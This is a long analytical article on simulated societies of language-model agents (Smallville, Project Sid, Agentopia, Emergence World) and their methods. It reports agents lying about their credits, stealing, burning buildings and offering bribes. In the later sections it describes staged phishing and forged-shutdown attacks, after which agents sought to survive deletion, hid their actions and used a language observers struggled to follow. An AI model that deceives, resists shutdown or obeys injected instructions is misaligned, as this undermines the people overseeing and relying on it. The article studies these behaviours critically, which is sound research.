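After two days, the researchers asked all twenty-five residents about Isabella's party and Sam's candidacy for mayor. Thirteen knew about the party and eight knew that Sam was running. Each resident who claimed to know had a record in its memory stream of the conversation where it heard the news, so none of these answers was a lucky guess. The party may have become better known because Isabella works in a café, where she could invite customers.

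The researchers also asked every resident about every other resident, at the beginning and again at the end. They counted two residents as connected if each knew of the other, and they summarised the result as network density, the share of possible connections that exist:

density = 2E / (V(V − 1)),

where V is the number of residents and E the number of connected pairs. Twenty-five residents can form 300 pairs. Density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to about 222. Only six of the 453 answers behind these figures were invented.

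Some of the new acquaintances learned more than each other's names. Sam ran into Latoya in the park, where she told him she was taking pictures for a photography project, and when they met again he asked how it was going. But the standard for counting a connection is low, and the software prompts a resident to consider reacting whenever someone comes into view, so it is not surprising that residents of such a small village met.

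Twelve residents besides Isabella heard about the party, and five came. Park and colleagues interviewed the other seven. Three said they were busy, including Rajiv, a painter with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to go that day. This fits how Smallville works, because residents mostly follow the day's schedule, and an invitation has little effect unless it gets into one. But the model produced each explanation afterwards from the resident's memories, so it may be a plausible excuse rather than the actual cause.

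The designers supplied the party's host, occasion, time and place, and left the rest to the residents. Maria's date with Klaus was partly the designers' doing, since they wrote her crush into her character description but not the idea of inviting him. All of this comes from a single run, so we can't tell whether five guests was a typical turnout.

### What went wrong in Smallville

Residents seldom invented whole events, but they often added details to real ones. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor, and when an interviewer asked about it, she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which she and Sam had never discussed. The model had filled out her thin memory with a plausible detail. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had written *The Wealth of Nations*, because the model gave him the biography of the famous Adam Smith from its training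 data.

Retrieval also failed in the other direction. Rajiv said that he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy.

Residents also made mistakes about places. Some walked into closed shops or an occupied one-person bathroom because they lacked the information that people get from a locked door. The model had only words to go by, and most "dorm bathrooms" do hold several people. Learning more about the town could also lead to worse choices. Many residents had lunch at the café at first, but some later switched to the bar, which the designers had meant for evenings.

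Invented details can also spread through conversation. If Isabella tells a customer about Sam's announcement, the customer's memory stream will contain a real conversation about an event nobody planned. Park and colleagues' check would then confirm that the customer had heard the claim, but not that it was true.

### Noticing other people and dividing up the work

Altera's researchers wanted to know whether residents could do more than throw a party and develop occupations, laws and a culture. Their *Minecraft* residents have a social awareness module, which interprets what others intend and how they feel. *Project Sid* tests this module by removing it.

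In a small test, a chef had a limited supply of food and four hungry neighbours. The designers had written the neighbours' attitudes towards him, which ranged from fond to hostile, but he had to work these out from conversation. He gave more food to the neighbours he thought valued him most.

A larger test placed fifty residents with different personalities on one map for four hours, or twelve game days. Altera used a language model to score how likeable each resident's written traits were, on a scale from 0 to 10, and then to score how likeable the resident seemed from the notes that others had made about it. For residents whom at least five others had assessed, the best-fitting line was

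perceived = 4.33 + 0.373 × written.

Neighbours would rate a resident whose traits scored 2 at about 5.1, and one whose traits scored 9 at about 7.7. Without the social modules, the slope was only 0.161, and the same two residents would get 4.6 and 5.7. Neighbours rated pleasant residents higher in both cases, but the modules made the difference much larger. Fewer residents formed a view of introverts. Since the designers wrote the traits, this experiment mainly shows that a written personality affects how other residents see its owner.

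The experiment on occupations gave the residents less to start from. Thirty residents with the same personality shared a village for twenty minutes. They started with no assigned jobs, only a common goal to survive together and create an efficient village. Their memories contained the locations of the town hall, farmland, a pasture, a forest, and a cave with coal, iron and diamonds. Every five to ten seconds, the software had the model set a new goal for each resident, based on the shared goal and what the resident knew about everyone else.

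After each run, GPT-4o inferred residents' occupations from the sequence of their goals. The village included farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most residents stuck to one occupation. 虎嗅网's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese feature article on agent societies, reports fifteen occupations.

The residents' actions matched these labels, which on their own would be only one model's description of another model's stated intentions. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, guards built fences, and artists picked flowers. Residents in one occupation rarely did the typical work of another.

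Without social awareness, the residents' occupations were no longer stable and varied much less. Altera measured the variety with entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of residents in each occupation. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 if all thirty residents farm, 1 if they split evenly between two occupations, and about 3.9 if they spread evenly over fifteen. Seeing that the village already has plenty of farmers gives a resident a reason to do something else. Without that information, a resident will tend to choose whatever the shared goal suggests first.

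The designers still strongly influenced which occupations appeared. If a resident's memory mentions farmland and a cave full of ore, farming and mining are obvious choices. When Altera changed the shared goal to building a military society, scouts and strategists appeared, and an artistic village produced curators and collectors. The removal test is better evidence of interaction between residents than anything in Smallville's party, because the stable division of labour disappeared even though the places and the goal stayed the same. It doesn't show whether dividing up the work made the village more productive, since entropy measures only how varied the occupations were.

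### Following laws and forming norms

For its experiment on law, Altera wrote a constitution that required residents to pay 20 percent of their possessions in tax. At a signal every two minutes, 25 taxpayers had 20 seconds to put items into a community chest. Three other residents, the influencers, campaigned either for or against taxes. An election manager collected opinions on the law, turned them into amendments and held a vote. The amended constitution took effect halfway through the twenty-minute run.

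In the first half, the taxpayers paid about 20 percent whichever side the influencers were on, but their opinions shifted and they voted accordingly. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the amended law set a rate of 5 to 10 percent, and average payments fell from 20 percent to 9 percent. Pro-tax influencers had the opposite effect.

Altera repeated the experiment with a constitution that stayed the same however the residents voted, and payments stayed the same too. In the original experiment, then, the influencers changed votes, the votes changed the law, and the residents paid the new rate. The influencers did not talk residents into paying less than the law required.

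In another comparison, residents lacked the social, goal and grounding modules. Payments then rose after the halfway point no matter which side was campaigning, so the influencers no longer steered the result. Removing all three modules together makes it impossible to tell from this test which of them mattered.

The designers supplied nearly everything here, including the tax, the chests, the voting procedure and the two campaigns. The residents decided how much to pay and how to vote. They paid the constitution's 20 percent tax honestly even though the village had no police or penalties, but this may be much the same behaviour as following a prompt. The constitution reaches each resident as written text, and developers train language models to follow written instructions.

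Many rules in a real community are unwritten. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024) looks at how simulated residents might come to share such rules. It used Smallville's town and gave the residents conflicting values and preferences. One resident, a longtime smoker, gradually accepted "no smoking indoors" as a rule of his own. He later noticed another resident smoking indoors and reminded him of the rule.

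The study distinguishes descriptive norms (what people usually do) from injunctive norms (what people think one ought to do). Injunctive norms were easier to establish. A likely reason is that one resident can state an injunctive norm to another in a sentence, while a descriptive norm requires many residents to behave alike and others to notice. Residents who promoted a norm, whom the study calls norm entrepreneurs, could influence which norms took hold.

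The smoker's script didn't tell him to change his mind, but the researchers had created the disagreement and added an architecture to Smallville's software specifically to foster norms. The outcome is also very familiar from human writing, and Smallville's residents were unusually easy to persuade. A rule that people don't already have, such as an arbitrary greeting, would better test whether residents can form norms among themselves.

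Such strong hints are common in the field. According to 虎嗅网, a September 2026 review of 576 language-model simulations found that 50.6 percent of the prompts contained restrictions that could influence or even decide the result.

### Spreading topics and a religion

Altera's largest analysed run put 500 residents on one map for two and a half hours. Six towns had 33 residents each, and the rest were scattered across the countryside. The software generated a name and a personality for each resident. Altera then used a language model to summarise the residents' goals as topics, such as ecology, dance and meditation, and tracked how often each topic came up.

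Topics varied by town, with environmental themes popular in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater, and they rose and fell at different times. Country residents produced fewer topics per head than town residents. Population density may explain the difference. Based on the map's dimensions, the towns were about sixteen times as densely populated, so a remark there had many more potential listeners.

Nobody assigned these topics, which makes them one of the less scripted results in *Project Sid*. It is less clear that they spread from one resident to another. With only 33 randomly generated personalities in a town, a few nature lovers could end up together by chance. The residents also knew the towns' names, and a name like Woodhaven might suggest an interest in trees. Rerunning the simulation with the names swapped would help separate these explanations, but Altera analyzed only one run.

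Altera deliberately introduced Pastafarianism, a real parody religion whose followers worship a Flying Spaghetti Monster. Twenty residents of Meadowbrook began as its priests, with personalities that made them eager to convert others. Altera counted anyone who said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and anyone who said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect one. Both groups were still growing after two hours, and the religion reached other towns as priests and converts travelled.

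The designers set up the priests as missionaries but left open whether others would repeat the message and how far it would spread. Some converts used the religious terms frequently, which suggests more than a passing mention. But residents were counted as converts based on the words they used, so one who declined to worship the Spaghetti Monster would count as a direct convert, and one who was only talking about food could count as an indirect convert. The total also could never fall, because Altera's categories allowed residents to move towards the religion but not away from it. The result is good evidence that a phrase can spread through a population of residents, but much weaker evidence that they adopted a religion.

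Altera's researchers acknowledge a similar limit on the whole project. They say it cannot simulate a society inventing things like democracy or money for the first time, because its residents run on models that have already learned about them from human writing.

### Living for ten years

All these runs are too short to study parts of social life that take longer, such as a career or a long friendship. Xintao Wang and colleagues built *Agentopia* to study these by simulating ten years in the lives of 100 residents. A Chinese news report, 网易's *让100个Agent在虚拟世界里生活10年，米哈游发了篇论文* (2026), credits the paper to the game company miHoYo, which would have an obvious use for characters that develop over time.

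Agentopia simulates ten years one week at a time. According to *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, residents plan each week, contact each other to arrange meetings, carry out their activities and review the week. The software then works out the consequences. Each resident keeps a weekly diary, but older diaries drop out of the prompt, so a resident remembers the details of a distant week only if it copied them into a separate notes file. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026), which compares Agentopia with its own design, adds that the software revises residents' profiles once a year.

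According to a summary of *Agentopia*, a full run takes about 567,000 calls to the model and 13.7 billion tokens. If each year has 52 weeks, that is about eleven calls per resident per week. Agentopia makes fewer calls per week than Smallville, where a single short chat between John and Eddy needed at least eight. But its calls are much larger, averaging about 24,000 tokens each, while Smallville's model could handle only about 4,000 at a time.

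The paper reports a wide range of unscripted social behaviour over the ten years, but its most specific numbers are about what happened when the researchers used these lives to train the model. They defined a "life reward", a score meant to reflect human well-being, and trained the model with rejection sampling. In this method, the model generates many examples of behaviour, and the researchers keep only those that lead to high scores and train the model to behave more like them.

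Residents running on the trained model won the respect of 24.2 percent more peers and were liked by 15.9 percent more. The model also scored 15.6 percent higher on the CoSER Test, which measures how well a model plays a character. Its scores within that test rose by 23.7 percent for seeming human and 16.4 percent for staying true to the character.

The improvement on CoSER is the stronger result because the test lies outside the simulation. Inside the simulation, the peers who like and respect a resident are themselves language models, so the model may have learned either to be good company or to do what other copies of a language model rate highly. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* notes that Agentopia acknowledges this limit.

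Training also affects what residents do when nobody directs them. Agentopia supplies the profiles, the positions residents can hold, the weekly routine and the reward, and the residents form their own relationships. After training, no prompt has to tell a resident to be likeable, because the model has already learned from the lives that scored well. The resident's sociability is then partly the choice of the designers, who set the reward, even though the instructions don't mention it.

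Residents start to repeat themselves in long runs, a problem that Smallville's two-day run could hardly reveal. In *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, Luo Huan ran five residents in one apartment on a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 397 billion in the original Agentopia. In early tests, the residents' weekly reflections became word-for-word copies after three to five weeks. The copying stopped when Luo varied the review questions.

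The daily schedule also affected how often descriptions repeated. In a ten-week run with one solo activity per day, 58 percent of the usable activity descriptions were exact duplicates. With four slots per day the figure was 10 percent, although Luo ran each version only once. In three longer runs of about a year each, 14 to 18 percent were duplicates, and around a tenth of all activity records had at least one missing answer. A much larger model would probably repeat itself less. Still, anyone who takes a stable routine as a sign of a settled character should first check whether the model is copying its own earlier text.

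The three long runs started with the same five residents, and the designers changed nothing between runs, but the residents' lives went differently. By week 40, the summaries for a resident called Aaron Whitfield focused on guilt about his family under deadline pressure in one run, on writing as a way of avoiding things in another, and on a promised visit that friends had encouraged in the third. Chance in the model's output was enough to produce these differences. That is a good reason to be careful with Smallville's party and Altera's religion, since each result comes from one run.

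## What happened when towns ran for fifteen days under scarcity?

In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues ran five identical towns, each with ten residents, from 29 March to 14 April 2026. A resident who did nothing would run out of energy and die, usually within a week.

Four of the towns each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth used all four, with three residents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. All five towns had the same map, rules, news, weather and cast. Each had its own Mira, a behaviour analyst, and its own Flora, a resource strategist, and these shared names later caused some confusion in the press.

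### Earning, stealing and voting

Residents use compute credits to recharge at home. To earn more, they go to a landmark called Victory Arch every few days and pitch their recent achievements to the other residents, who vote on which of them deserve a grant. A pitch counts only if it links to something the resident has produced, such as a blog post or the log of a program. Residents can also ask their neighbours for credits or steal them.

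A thief takes all the victim's credits, up to ten, and then automatically runs home. The victim and anyone nearby will know who did it. Arson closes a building for four hours. If the building is someone's home, the owner presumably can't recharge there until the fire is out. Residents can also punch each other, but a punch can't kill. Akkil and colleagues say that residents die only when their energy runs out or when the town votes to remove them.

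Any resident can put a proposal to the town hall, where a hidden administrator carries out the ones that pass. A proposal can amend the constitution, distribute shared resources, or create or delete a resident. It needs 70 percent in favour, or seven votes in a town of ten. The proposer's vote counts automatically, so a proposal needs six more votes to pass, and four opponents can block it.

### How the five towns ended

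Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and published figures from one representative run of each. They report that the numbers varied between runs but the overall pattern did not.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | New articles | Public posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | 249 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate turnout, 55–85% in favour | 12 | 281 |
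| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes of any town, close to 55% in favour | 15 | 360 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | A few proposals, mostly approved | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes | 0 | 12 |

Crimes here are successful punches, thefts and fires. The articles are additions to a constitution that began with five.

The Claude residents passed about a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive residents, a rule that public research claims must be testable, and a system of trust scores. Their approval rate was 98 percent, with only about seven votes against proposals in the whole run. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85 percent as a sign of rubber-stamping. The voting rule partly explains the high rate. A proposal passed as soon as six others supported it, and the town cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal. Most measures therefore probably passed before the last three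 residents had voted, so any objections those three had would not appear in the figures.

Fighting broke out in the Grok town within hours. At 18:25 on the first day, Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, punched Anchor and said, "Pay for that." Anchor punched back. Anchor was the town's conflict mediator, but the role description called for more conflict. At 19:33 Flora threatened Anchor over unpaid taxes, and five minutes later she stole Anchor's credits. Anchor called her a thief and threatened to put a bounty on her. Five residents had committed violations by the end of the day, and the punches, threats and thefts continued for the rest of the town's existence. Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc, incendiază orașe*, a Romanian news report, gives totals of dozens of attempted thefts, more than 100 assaults and six fires. One of the fires was at the police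 station, according to Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), a Chinese feature.

Punches can't kill, so the Grok residents most likely died because they failed to earn enough credits or failed to spend them on energy. Fighting would have taken up time they needed for both, and thefts would have emptied some accounts. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, puts the town's 180 crimes and its extinction side by side in the headline, but the Gemini residents committed crimes at about the same rate and all survived. They committed 683 crimes in fifteen days, and the Grok residents committed 183 in about four, or around 4.6 per resident per day in each town.

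The Grok town's end date is uncertain by about a day. Akkil and colleagues say the town lasted four days, but their daily count of suspected violations includes fifteen new ones on 3 April, more than four days after Blackbox threw that punch on the evening of 29 March.

All ten GPT-5-mini residents died within seven days, having committed only two crimes. They talked about working together, but Huxiu reports that nobody did the work that would have earned credits. Nobody voted on the proposals that reached the town hall. The residents declared only one of 90 possible relationships, counting each direction separately. This is the clearest case of residents dying from scarcity alone, because there was almost no violence or theft.

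Akkil and colleagues label this outcome "dysfunction without governance", although they define that category as one in which the population is intact. The GPT-5-mini town better fits their definition of collapse, in which more than half the residents stop operating before the run ends. The mixed town fits that definition too. By that standard, three of the five towns collapsed, for different reasons.

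In their post on the company's website, Akkil and colleagues also write that agent societies hit tipping points instead of declining gradually. This is hard to reconcile with the Gemini town, where crime rose almost in a straight line for the whole run and the town neither recovered nor fell apart. They suggest that creativity makes agents unstable, because the Gemini town had both the richest conversation and the most crime. Public posts don't support this. The mixed town published more than the Gemini town with about half the crimes, and the Claude town published nearly as much with none.

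### Life and death in the mixed town

Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off after 8 April. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the residents had begun to restrain themselves. Their post points to a simpler explanation, that seven residents died and fewer were left to commit crimes. The plateau is therefore weak evidence of restraint.

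The deaths also changed how the town governed itself. If only living residents count, a group of three needs a unanimous vote to pass anything, because two out of three is 67 percent, which is below the passing threshold.

The survivors tried to find new members. The town hall marked a proposal to create a resident called Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared. Residents spent several days preparing anyway. They passed a welcome protocol, and Kade and Lovely, the two residents running on Claude, published a letter to the newcomer. They wrote that growing from three members to four would give the group "Byzantine fault tolerance", a reference to a classic result in computing that a group needs at least four members to reach agreement if one of them lies.

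Lovely also ran a small research programme with Kade. On day 12 she published an analysis of 2,110 logged actions to see whether aggression was related to scientific output, and included four predictions with probabilities so that others could score them later. She used a building tool 47 times to build a five-column brick monument to the residents who had died. Akkil and colleagues don't rely on her numbers, but they present the work as something a short test would have missed.

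The town's remaining wealth was extremely concentrated, more so than the published figures suggest. Akkil and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and rises towards 1 as one person comes to hold everything. The result was 0.48 in the Claude town, 0.51 in the Gemini town and 0.59 in the mixed town. But they included only living residents, and with n people the standard coefficient cannot exceed

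(n − 1) / n,

which is 0.90 for ten residents and 0.67 for three. A value of 0.59 among three people means that one of them held roughly nine tenths of the credits.

It is unclear how many crimes the mixed town had. The company's post gives a figure of 352, which Huxiu repeats, but in the paper, Akkil and colleagues list violations by resident for a total of 237. Flora and Mira account for 216 of these. A narrower definition of crime doesn't explain the lower total. If anything, it should be the higher one, because it includes at least one threat, which the 352 should leave out.

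### Checking residents' lies against the ledger

The software can count punches, thefts and fires because each one requires a specific tool, but lying requires only speech. To find lies, Akkil and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read every logged action in batches of fifty, including conversations, plans and diary entries, and flag anything that looked like deliberate deception.

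The researchers then checked every flag against records that residents couldn't alter. These included the votes, the proposals, the action log, and a ledger of every credit transfer, theft and reward.

| Town | Flags | False pleas of poverty | Other confirmed deception | Declared experiments | Not deception | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
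| Mixed | 28 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check confirmed 39 of the 81 flags as deception, and 32 of those were false claims of poverty. In a typical case, a resident told several neighbours that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent one, while the ledger showed that it still had credits. The resident probably hadn't forgotten its balance, because the prompt includes it at the start of every turn. The prompt also shows roughly how wealthy everyone else is, so the neighbours could have caught some of these lies.

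Mira, a resident of the Grok town, announced that her energy was at 0 percent and that she was dying, and asked for one credit. She had about fifteen credits at the time, but she repeated the plea and never recharged. Akkil and colleagues count this as fraud, and it may well be, but if her energy really was running out, she also failed to use credits that would have saved her.

The Claude town had no crimes and the most confirmed lies, and Akkil and colleagues conclude that a town can be free of crime and still be the worst at honesty. The absence of crime is well supported, but the honesty ranking is much less certain, because a town that survives longer has more time to lie. The ten Claude residents made 18 false pleas over fifteen days, or 0.12 per resident per day. The ten Grok residents made four over four days, or 0.10, which is nearly the same rate. The count also depends on how many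 neighbours a resident asked, since one false claim sent to five people produces five flags. The researchers estimate that all 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes.

The timing of these lies is more troubling. The classifier flagged no actions in the Claude town for nine days, then 29 between 7 and 14 April. Akkil and colleagues argue that the first week of a run may be enough to predict how it will end, because the towns' crime figures had already diverged by then. Someone who watched the Claude town for only that week would have correctly predicted its survival but seen no sign of the lying.

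Eleven of the Claude town's flags came from two experiments in which residents spread false information to see whether others would check it. In one, Anvil told Spark to post the false claim on a blog or the public billboard. Akkil and colleagues leave these flags out of the total because the residents had announced the experiments and the town's laws rewarded such tests. Whether the flags should count depends on the definition, but readers who saw the false claim were still deceived, at least for a while.

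The classifier was much less reliable in the other towns. It sometimes flagged residents for accurately reporting someone else's crime. When a Gemini resident complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and set a fire, the classifier labeled the accusation fabricated, but the logs showed that Anvil had done both. It also labeled honest offers to pay for votes as deception. Another 17 flags concerned claims of actions that no tool allows and no record can confirm, such as "I rewrote the ledger".

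Some of the confirmed cases are also open to question. Genome, a resident of the mixed town, announced "1 CC sent" two seconds after the transfer had failed for lack of credits. This might be a lie, or Genome might have assumed that the transfer had worked, which is the kind of mistake Altera built its action-awareness module to prevent.

Akkil and colleagues looked separately for bribes and bought votes. Offers were common. The Grok residents alone made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers to pay someone to harm or pressure a third resident. But across all five towns, the researchers counted only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes. In one trade, Flora and Genome in the Grok town voted for each other's proposals, with no credits involved. In the other, a resident of the mixed town received credits for a vote, then returned them and declared that "the Signal is not for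 sale". This resident never delivered the vote, so the second trade arguably shouldn't count as completed.

Residents rarely completed deals to buy votes, but this doesn't show that they were principled, since a resident who offers a bribe and then doesn't pay is still willing to corrupt a vote. In the deals that fell through, the promised payment never arrived, the other resident voted the opposite way, or someone returned the money.

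The researchers also confirmed that three claims about the state of the town were false. The first denied a theft in the Gemini town. The second was that a proposal had passed, when the town had rejected it 37 hours earlier. The speaker had voted on that proposal and so had reason to know the result. The third claim, that Lux existed, is harder to call a lie because the town hall had marked Lux's creation as implemented.

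All these figures are minimums. The researchers checked only the actions the classifier had flagged, and the classifier processed actions in batches of fifty, with long texts cut off at 300 characters. It would probably miss a lie that depended on something from the day before, or one that worked by omission. Technical failures also left up to 200 actions unexamined in each of the Claude and Grok towns. Because the classifier is a Gemini model, it may have flagged the Gemini residents less readily.

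### Mira and Flora

The story that attracted the most attention was about two residents, Mira and Flora. Antena 3 reports that they fell in love, despaired at how badly their town was governed, and burned the town hall, a seaside pier and an office tower. Mira then felt guilty, broke up with Flora and killed herself by voting for her own deletion, leaving the message "See you in the permanent archive."

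Akkil and colleagues write in the company's post that Mira cast the decisive vote for her own removal after governance and the relationship broke down. In her diary she called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

Press reports disagree about which town this happened in. *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, another Romanian report, places the couple in the all-Gemini town, while Huxiu places them in the mixed town. The mixed town is much more likely, because all ten residents of the Gemini town were alive at the end of the published run, so none had been removed. In the mixed town, seven residents died, and Mira and Flora set nearly all the fires. Both ran on Gemini in that town too, so "two Gemini agents" is accurate but easy to misread. The researchers ran each town several times, so the episode could in principle come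 from an unpublished run of the Gemini town, but nothing in the post suggests this.

The number of fires is also uncertain. Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by resident lists 28 fires for Flora and 25 for Mira, but their longer account of Flora's arson gives 56 for her. The breakdown totals 55 for the whole town, so the 56 may include everyone's fires. But 28 looks too low for Flora. A neighbour accused her on day 10 of having burned 27 buildings, and the longer account describes her burning twelve on day 12. If both are right, she must have set at least 39 fires.

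Mira could be deleted only because the town had a law allowing it and other residents had voted for her removal. ThePrint, an Indian news site, quotes *The Guardian* as reporting that the others drafted this "agent removal act" because they were so concerned about the pair's behaviour. Mira's own vote took the total over 70 percent, but most of the required votes had come from her neighbours. Press reports described her end as suicide or "self-deletion", which leaves out the other residents' role; it was closer to the expulsion of an arsonist who agreed to go.

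It is also unclear how much to read into the romance and the remorse. Residents describe their relationships by picking from a list of twenty labels, including rival, best friend and romantic partner, and their prompt encourages them to hug, kiss and flirt. Mira's diary gives a reason for her vote, but the same model produced both, much as a model produced the Smallville residents' excuses for missing a party. The logs show that she voted for her own removal, but they can't establish that she felt guilty, and her remark about coherence doesn't mention guilt.

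The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards has an entry on the episode, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026). It describes the arson and self-deletion as harmful behaviours that raise concerns about using autonomous AI in the real world. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which doesn't mention the other residents' votes.

### The second run

Emergence AI started a second season of towns on 29 June, with the same ten characters but newer models. According to Qubit, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 each had their own town, alongside the mixed town. The season was still running when the company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, discussed the project in Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), an interview published on 6 July.

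This time the researchers did not leave the residents alone for the whole run. After the first few days they staged three attacks, all of them through the mailboxes and the public noticeboard that residents used every day. Qubit describes them in detail:

- **Day 4, phishing.** Messages directed residents to an outside web page that promised free credits and supplied code for them to run. One message was anonymous, and another appeared to come from a neighbour. A later wave put the code in the message itself, to reach residents who hadn't clicked.
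- **Day 10, a false alarm.** A forged circular from the town hall announced that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI projects, including the town and its residents. The researchers wanted to see whether anyone would check the story before acting on it.
- **Day 13, stolen diaries.** A search tool appeared in five public places and let anyone read the others' private diaries and notes. The researchers stated openly that it came from a hack, so no resident could think that using it was legitimate.

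The phishing attack works because a language model does not firmly separate the text it reads from the instructions it should follow. Qubit reports that some residents recognised the scam and fell for it anyway. Over the whole run, residents stole from each other, burned down the bank, invented their own language and discussed how to contact people outside the simulation.

Barkley (2026) adds in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that residents accepted false information from each other without checking it and voted to "kill" another resident. When they believed people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion. The researchers also told Barkley that residents tried to hide their actions and that human observers struggled to follow the new language.

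Theft, arson and a vote to remove a neighbour happened again with stronger models, so they were not peculiar to the cheaper ones that Akkil and colleagues used in the spring. It is harder to say whether the newer models behaved better or worse. A resident who looks for a way to survive deletion after reading an official shutdown notice is responding to a threat that was absent from the first run, and the spring residents might have done the same. Running the older models through the same three attacks would help to answer that, as would running the newer models in a second set of towns without attacks.

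## Does the behaviour come from the character, the model or the instructions?

Flora had the same role description in the Claude and Grok towns of Emergence World. The description, which Akkil and colleagues print with the other residents' prompts, casts her as a resource strategist who should use taxes, bounties and penalties to make doing nothing expensive. In the Claude town, she did this through legislation, proposing an "inaction tax" on stagnant residents that passed on the first day. In the Grok town, she threatened Anchor over unpaid taxes and then stole Anchor's credits.

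Three things could have shaped what each Flora did. Her character is the text that only she receives, such as her role and personality. The instructions are the text that every resident receives, including the rules and the descriptions of the tools. The model is the trained network that turns this text into actions. To measure the effect of one, a researcher has to change it and keep the other two fixed. Builders of simulated towns have rarely done this, so most of the evidence comes from comparisons they made for other reasons.

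### Playing a part

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds compare a chatbot to an actor, who can play a murderer without wanting anyone dead. A model continues a text to suit the character, so it writes lies for a liar without necessarily having any aim that the lies would serve.

Their example is a game of twenty questions. A chatbot announces that it has thought of an object and answers yes or no to each question. At the end the user asks what the object was, then regenerates the reply. The new reply may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The chatbot had not chosen an object at the start, and each answer only narrowed down which objects it could plausibly name.

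Flora's plans may be just as undecided until she acts. Her role allows a tax, a threat or a theft, and the model has to choose one. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, call this underspecification, meaning that many different ways of making decisions can produce equally convincing text. They expect the model to fill the gap with stereotypes or with whatever the wording of the prompt happens to suggest. Training a model on stories may not help much, because it can improve how a character explains its motives without making the character act on them.

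The actions can still be harmful. Flora emptied Anchor's account whether or not anything in the model wanted the credits. Shanahan and his co-authors argue similarly that a chatbot playing a character who fears death could do real damage if it has tools to act with.

Models also portray characters less faithfully the worse the characters' morals are, according to *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), a test of fictional role play. The models did worst with deceit and manipulation, which they often replaced with open aggression. One incident in the Grok town fits this pattern, though it is only one. Blackbox, an intelligence specialist who is supposed to gather secrets and trade on them, started the fighting there with a punch.

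This weakness affects how to interpret a peaceful town. If a model refuses to play a thief, that is reassuring to someone testing AI agents, but it makes the town less like a real one.

### Politeness from training

Park and colleagues noticed that Smallville's residents were too polite. Mei, for example, greeted her husband John formally and ended their chats by telling him how good it had been to talk. The researchers suspected that this came from instruction tuning, the stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow requests and be helpful.

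Isabella's party planning shows how a habit of the model can become part of a character. Other residents suggested that she add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. These ideas had little to do with her interests, but she rarely said no. Her agreeable replies went into her memory stream, where later searches could find them. When an interviewer later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

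A resident who rarely refuses is also easy to recruit to a cause. The smoker who came to accept a ban on indoor smoking, and the neighbours who passed on news of the party, may have cooperated partly because of how OpenAI trained its model. Real villagers, or residents running on a more argumentative model, might have been harder to persuade.

### Same role, different model

Akkil and colleagues compare the same role, Kade, on two models. Kade is a risk researcher who takes risks that others avoid, wagers resources on uncertain outcomes and challenges neighbours to high-stakes competitions. Kade broke the rules in 3 of 4,122 actions (0.07 percent) when run on Claude in the mixed town. The rate was about fifty times as high, at 3.6 percent, when Kade ran on Grok in the Grok town. The paper concludes that rule-breaking depends on the model, not the role.

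The comparison changes Kade's neighbours as well as the model. Kade had a mixture of neighbours in one town and nine Grok neighbours in the other, where the first punches came within hours. A comparison with the Claude town has the same problem, because Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions there but had nine Claude neighbours. Changing the model in a single-model town always changes the neighbours too.

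A better test would place one Grok resident among nine Claude residents, and one Claude resident among nine Grok residents, giving the lone resident Kade's role each time. If the Grok version of Kade still broke rules in 3 or 4 percent of its actions, the model would be the likely cause.

The role seems to have mattered little in the Grok town. Kade's 3.6 percent was below the town's average of 4.6 percent, even though Kade's role is the most explicit about taking risks.

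The mixed town allows a comparison between residents who had the same model and the same neighbours but different characters. In this table, a violation is an act of violence, a theft or a fire.

| Model | Resident | Role | Actions that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Flora | Resource strategist | 7.8% |
| Gemini | Mira | Behaviour analyst | 3.1% |
| Gemini | Anchor | Conflict mediator | 0.6% |
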